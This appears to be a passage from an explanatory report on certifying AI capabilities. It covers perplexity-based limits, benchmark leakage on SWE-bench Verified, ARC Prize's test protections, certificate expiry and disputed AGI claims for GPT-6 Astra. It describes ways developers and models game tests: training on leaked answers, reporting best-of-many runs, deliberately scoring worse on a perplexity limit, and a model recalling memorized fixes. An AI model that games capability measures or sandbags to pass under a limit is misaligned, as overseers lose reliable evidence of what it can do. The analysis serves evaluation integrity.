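That does not mean OpenAI broke the code. In May 2026, the company published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the code and California law (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A regulator would need to check the tiers in the governance document, and a reader comparing companies should not assume that "Critical" is also a legal category.

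### Limiting AI by how well it predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. TNW's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that their suggested measure, from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens, with *p*ᵢ the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next,

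perplexity = exp( −(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n* ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it raises those probabilities to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so an agreed limit would be a perplexity that models could not go below without stronger safeguards.

Perplexity gives a continuous measure without a separate test for every danger. Developers can calculate it during training and extrapolate the trend, which could make early warnings easier. Companies would have to use the same hidden texts and adjust for how their models divide text into tokens.

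Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

There are serious objections to limiting a model's capabilities by its perplexity. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at carrying out an attack without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while the danger grew. Changing the harness around a model can also raise its abilities without changing its perplexity, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. And a developer trying to stay under the limit needs a worse score, which is much easier to produce than a better one.

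Perplexity could still help decide when to run more expensive tests, since a large improvement would be a good reason to look for dangerous abilities. A lack of improvement would not justify skipping the search.

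## Keeping a certificate valid when developers build to the test

Once a threshold is public and worth reaching, developers will aim for it. This does no harm if they can reach it only by building a better system, but there are often easier ways. A developer can train on the test's own tasks or close copies of them, try many configurations and report the best, or choose a definition that the system already meets.

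Suppose Tally's true success rate on letters is 78%, just short of the 80% gate, but some of the test letters were in its training data and it gets all of those right. If *L* is the share of letters that leaked, its expected score is

*L* + (1 − *L*) × 0.78.

If nine in 100 letters have leaked, that becomes 80%. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the letters may have been on a web page that the developer copied along with millions of others.

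Developers can raise a system's score by choosing among settings, even if the test hasn't leaked. If Tally has six equally good settings and its maker tries each on 100 new letters, the chance that at least one scores 80 or more is over 90%, compared with a little over a third for a single setting. The remedy is to choose the setting on practice letters, then test it once on letters that nobody has used.

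OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra carried the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", Fortune (2026) reported. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that companies across the industry rerun tests under different conditions to get higher scores, a practice known as benchmaxxing. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published page listed it as 99.9%. These match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high reasoning effort, respectively. Choosing the higher score added only 1.3 points, whereas the choice of harness changed the score by about 37.

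### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming from 2024 to early 2026. In each of its 500 problems, a model receives a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it stood before the fix. The model writes its own fix without seeing the tests used to grade it, and the fix must pass all of them. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers had checked 1,699 problems from an older collection.

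In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them. In 49, the tests required one particular way of writing the fix. In one of these, the tests expect a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so many correct solutions fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the report hadn't asked for.

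The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so its 59% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole set. But the 82 faulty problems still make up 16.4% of the full 500. If none of them could be solved from the bug report alone, a system that hadn't memorized any answers could score at most 83.6%, and only a system that had could pass a ladder's gate at 85%.

Models had memorized some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the model recalled in its written reasoning a parameter from the project's later release notes. The tests required that parameter, but the problem did not clearly ask for it. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the six-month rise in the best score, though the model may have guessed some of the answers.

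OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced official fixes or exact details of the wording for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID. This shows that the problems had reached all three companies' training data, but not how many points this exposure added to any model's score.

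The faulty tests made the leaks more useful. A good programmer can do as well on a fair problem as someone who has seen the official fix, but when the tests require a name that appears nowhere in the problem, almost no one can pass without having seen the fix.

OpenAI has a stake in how the test is judged because its own models compete on it. Epoch AI sells no models, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark flawed.

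An outside tester would not have solved the problem. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed new results because they came from SWE-bench's maintainers rather than the models' developers. The maintainers tested current models with one shared agent, which stops each developer from choosing its best configuration but does not stop a model from reproducing answers it has memorized.

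OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's checks found fewer leaks in it, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI reports results from the public part, which future models may well train on. Tasks that experts write in private and grade by hand would stay valid longer but cost more.

### How ARC Prize protects its tests

ARC Prize runs something close to a certification scheme. It tests models itself, publishes verified scores and lets developers display a badge beside them. The rules are in its public testing policy.

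ARC Prize protects its tests mainly by keeping tasks secret. It makes some tasks public, but only a few trusted parties can see the private ones, which it uses for its competition. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, because testing them means sending the tasks to the companies' computers. Each company must agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize cannot directly check whether it has complied. ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may leak over time, so it plans to replace each test roughly once a year.

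Commercial models must also come from companies with more than $10 million a month in revenue. The idea is that a company with many paying customers needs a model that is good at more than puzzles. ARC Prize reports a single run, allows no web search, and tells companies not to use its tests to guide development.

Developers of open-source systems can apply too, if they publish the whole solution. ARC Prize inspects the code and runs it on the semi-private tasks, then accepts the score only if it is close enough to the system's score on the public tasks:

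| Test | Set that ARC Prize expects to be easier | Largest permitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Neither | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 15 points |

A large gap between the two scores can reveal that a system was tuned to the public tasks. But the 3-point limit looks too tight. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks in each set, so if a system has a 50% chance on every task, its two scores will differ by more than 3 points about 65% of the time by luck alone. Matching the two sets carefully would reduce this problem but not remove it.

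The 15-point limit has the opposite fault at the bottom of the scale. It applies in both directions, so a system that scores 14% on public games and zero on hidden ones would pass, even though that is the pattern expected from a system tuned to the public games.

ARC Prize expects models to score higher on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games than on the public ones, which it considers harder. At least two commercial models have scored lower on the hidden games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reportedly scored 99.9% and 35%. A 65-point gap would disqualify an open-source entry, but ARC Prize doesn't apply its gap limits to commercial models and only tracks how their gaps change over time.

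A small gap does not prove honesty either, because a system can do equally well on both sets if both have leaked. ARC Prize therefore treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the hidden tasks have become known.

Three outside academics, from New York University, the Santa Fe Institute and Columbia, review the policy and methods but not each result. This limit matters because ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies whose models it tests. It discloses these donations, promises that donors get no influence or early access to tasks, and requires staff with an interest in a company to stay out of decisions about it.

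If ARC Prize suspects that someone has targeted its hidden tasks or otherwise manipulated a result, it investigates, and its board takes the academics' advice before recommending what to do. ARC Prize can remove the result, announce the removal and bar the developer permanently. The policy doesn't mention an appeal to someone outside the organization, and a ladder that copied these penalties should add one because they are strong.

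### The $10,000 cap

The same policy caps each run on the semi-private tasks at $10,000. All 12 runs that ARC Prize published for GPT-6 Astra cost more than that, from $17,332 to $49,791. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page still says it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, although ARC Prize has edited the page to describe the two harnesses it used for Astra.

Neither page explains the conflict, nor does the announcement of Astra's results. ARC Prize may have paid less than the published figures. It calculates costs from retail prices and accepts donated computing credits, so its own spending may have stayed below $10,000. But according to TBPN Digest (2026), which summarizes an interview with co-founder Mike Knoop, the cap exists to stop companies from buying a high score with enormous amounts of computing, and donated computing would defeat that purpose just as easily.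 Alternatively, ARC Prize may have dropped the cap for ARC-AGI-3 and forgotten to change the text.

The cost doesn't make Astra's scores wrong, and ARC Prize published every figure. But the case undermines the rule, because a small developer with a $12,000 system would reasonably expect a refusal and might not apply. If ARC Prize made an exception for Astra, it should say so, explain why and state whether others can have the same treatment.

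### What a certificate must name

A certificate has to describe the test closely enough for someone else to repeat it, or at least to notice when a claim goes beyond it:

| Item | Example for Tally | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Tally 2.1 | A reader credits it with another version's results |
| Harness and settings | The laboratory's harness, high reasoning effort | A reader compares scores from different harnesses |
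| Tools | Accounting software, no web access | The system may have looked up the answers |
| Test | Hidden letters, version 3 | Nobody can tell whether a later leak affects the result |
| Attempts | One configuration, second attempt | The best of many tries looks like a typical result |
| Dates | Tested 3 March, expires 3 September | An old result looks current |
| Tester | The laboratory, paid by Tally's maker | A reader cannot judge who gains from the result |

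A report of Astra's best-known score would then read: "In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort with its provider's harness and no code execution, scored 99.9% in one run on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, at a retail cost of $18,817." This is too long for a headline, but changing any of these details could change the score or what it means.

The tester's software needs a version number too. Epoch AI made major changes to its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026, so a rise in scores that month could have come from the harness instead of the models.

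### When a certificate should end

A change to the model itself should end the certificate, because retraining can unintentionally weaken some skills. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, Astra did worse than its predecessor at customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning across long documents. A certificate for any of those skills should not have carried over to Astra. Changes to tools, harnesses or safety filters can have narrower effects, so it is often enough to repeat the gates they might affect.

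Companies can also change an online model without telling anyone. The certifier should require notice of every change, and can check for unannounced ones with a small set of hidden tasks each month. Suppose the laboratory sends Tally 50 new letters a month and investigates if Tally gets seven or more wrong. If Tally is still right 95% of the time, there will be a false alarm in about one month in 80. If its accuracy has fallen to 75%, the check has about a 98% chance of detecting the drop in the first month.

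A certificate can prove invalid even if the system never changes, because the test may turn out to be faulty. The laboratory withdraws a certificate when it learns that the evidence was never sound, whereas a certificate that was sound when issued expires once it is too old to rely on. For example, the laboratory would need to withdraw a certificate based on SWE-bench Verified if the model had trained on the answers before taking the test. If the answers leaked only after the test, the result is still sound evidence of how the model performed that day, and the certificate can remain valid until it expires.

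Feng and colleagues propose that third parties certify how independently an agent works. Their five levels describe the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. If Tally works alone but must ask a clerk to approve each payment, the clerk is an approver. If the firm switches off the approval step, the clerk becomes an observer, and the certificate should end even though the model hasn't changed.

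They also suggest using such certificates where several agents work together. For example, if Tally sends a payment request to a bank's agent, the bank would want to know whether a person has checked it.

Autonomy of this kind is harder to exaggerate than a test score, since an inspector can see whether the software has an approval step. But a developer can include that step without ensuring that anyone reviews the requests properly. A clerk who faces 400 approval requests a day will probably approve them without reading them, so the certifier should also submit payments with deliberate errors and check how often clerks reject them.

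### The AGI claims made for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026). He also said people might look back on Astra as the model that brought AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim this.

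Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang's post mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra. Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March. Astra came out more than five months after that, so its results cannot have been his original reason for holding that view.

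OpenAI could have used its charter's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it has not shown that Astra meets it. The most relevant published results were 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating business workflows. Without human scores on the same tasks, neither figure shows that Astra outperforms people. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional work.

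The choice of test also affects how big an advance Astra seems to be. With the same standard harness, its score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times its predecessor's. On Artificial Analysis's broad index of general reasoning, both models scored 61.

On 10 September, the AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over the decades. They range from Turing's imitation game to the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The Society found no generally accepted test of AGI, and nobody had tested Astra on some of the proposed abilities.

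The Society also addressed which system deserves credit for a result. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had formalized and verified it. The Society argued that the discovery therefore does not count as something Astra can do, and it was right. Astra deserves credit for the formal checking, which is impressive in itself, but a certificate for Astra could not list the discovery, just as one for Tally 2.1 could not list the results of an unreleased Tally 3.

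The same principle applies to the Society's own table. Its entry for Turing's test is based on earlier GPT models, so it is not a result for Astra.

### One claim under five kinds of definition

Without an agreed definition, a claimant can choose the one that fits. The claim that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult passed under only one of the five kinds of definition that Aguilera Briones tried, using a procedure called DAF-AGI. Astra's results from September 2026 would change some of the evidence but would not settle the matter:

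| What the definition measures | Verdict on 2024–2025 evidence | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Passes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough | High scores on many tests that OpenAI selected |
| Economic work | Undetermined | No GDPval result from OpenAI |
| Place on a scale of capabilities | Fails | No agreed list of tasks for rating it |
| Match with a human mental profile | Fails | Official scores had reached only GPT-5 by August |
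| Efficiency at learning new skills | Fails | Beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize did not call it AGI |

Much of the claim's force comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", which suggests that the system meets the mental-profile definition by matching such an adult across every ability, including long-term memory. The evidence meets only the easier performance definition, which requires a system to beat the adult on some set of tasks that the claimant may choose.

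Aguilera Briones also rated how well each kind of definition could settle a public dispute. The five criteria are whether the definition gives a test that a system can fail, fixes the range of abilities in advance, specifies whether autonomy is necessary, names a precise standard of comparison, and has a threshold whose meaning stays the same over time. The performance definition, the only one under which the claim passed, got "partial" on the first and "low" on the other four. The mental-profile and learning definitions got "high" on three and "partial" on two.

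The next questions in DAF-AGI are who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the definition. The answers carry no score, because a definition can be sound even if its author profits from it. For Astra, OpenAI wrote the charter's definition, sells the model and employs the person who announced the AGI era. Huang sells the chips. No outsider certified either claim, so readers have good reason to ask for the evidence.

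The ratings all come from one person, so they are less trustworthy than the questions. Aguilera Briones grouped the definitions differently and still found the conflict, but acknowledges that regrouping is no substitute for independent raters.

Supporters of an AGI claim can reply that the strict definitions are too demanding to be useful. Aguilera Briones accepts this as legitimate if they openly present it as an argument about which definition to adopt. Critics can choose a convenient definition too. After Huang's announcement, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that it offered no evidence or definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes Marcus for switching from the ten-ability definition of AGI, which he had helped write, to a harder list of ten tasks from a bet, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

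Forrester may be right about the difficulty, but the bet, unlike the September claims, uses a test set before Astra existed. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage named ten tasks, of which a system must complete eight. Anyone can check Astra against that list, and neither side can change the pass mark now that results are coming in.
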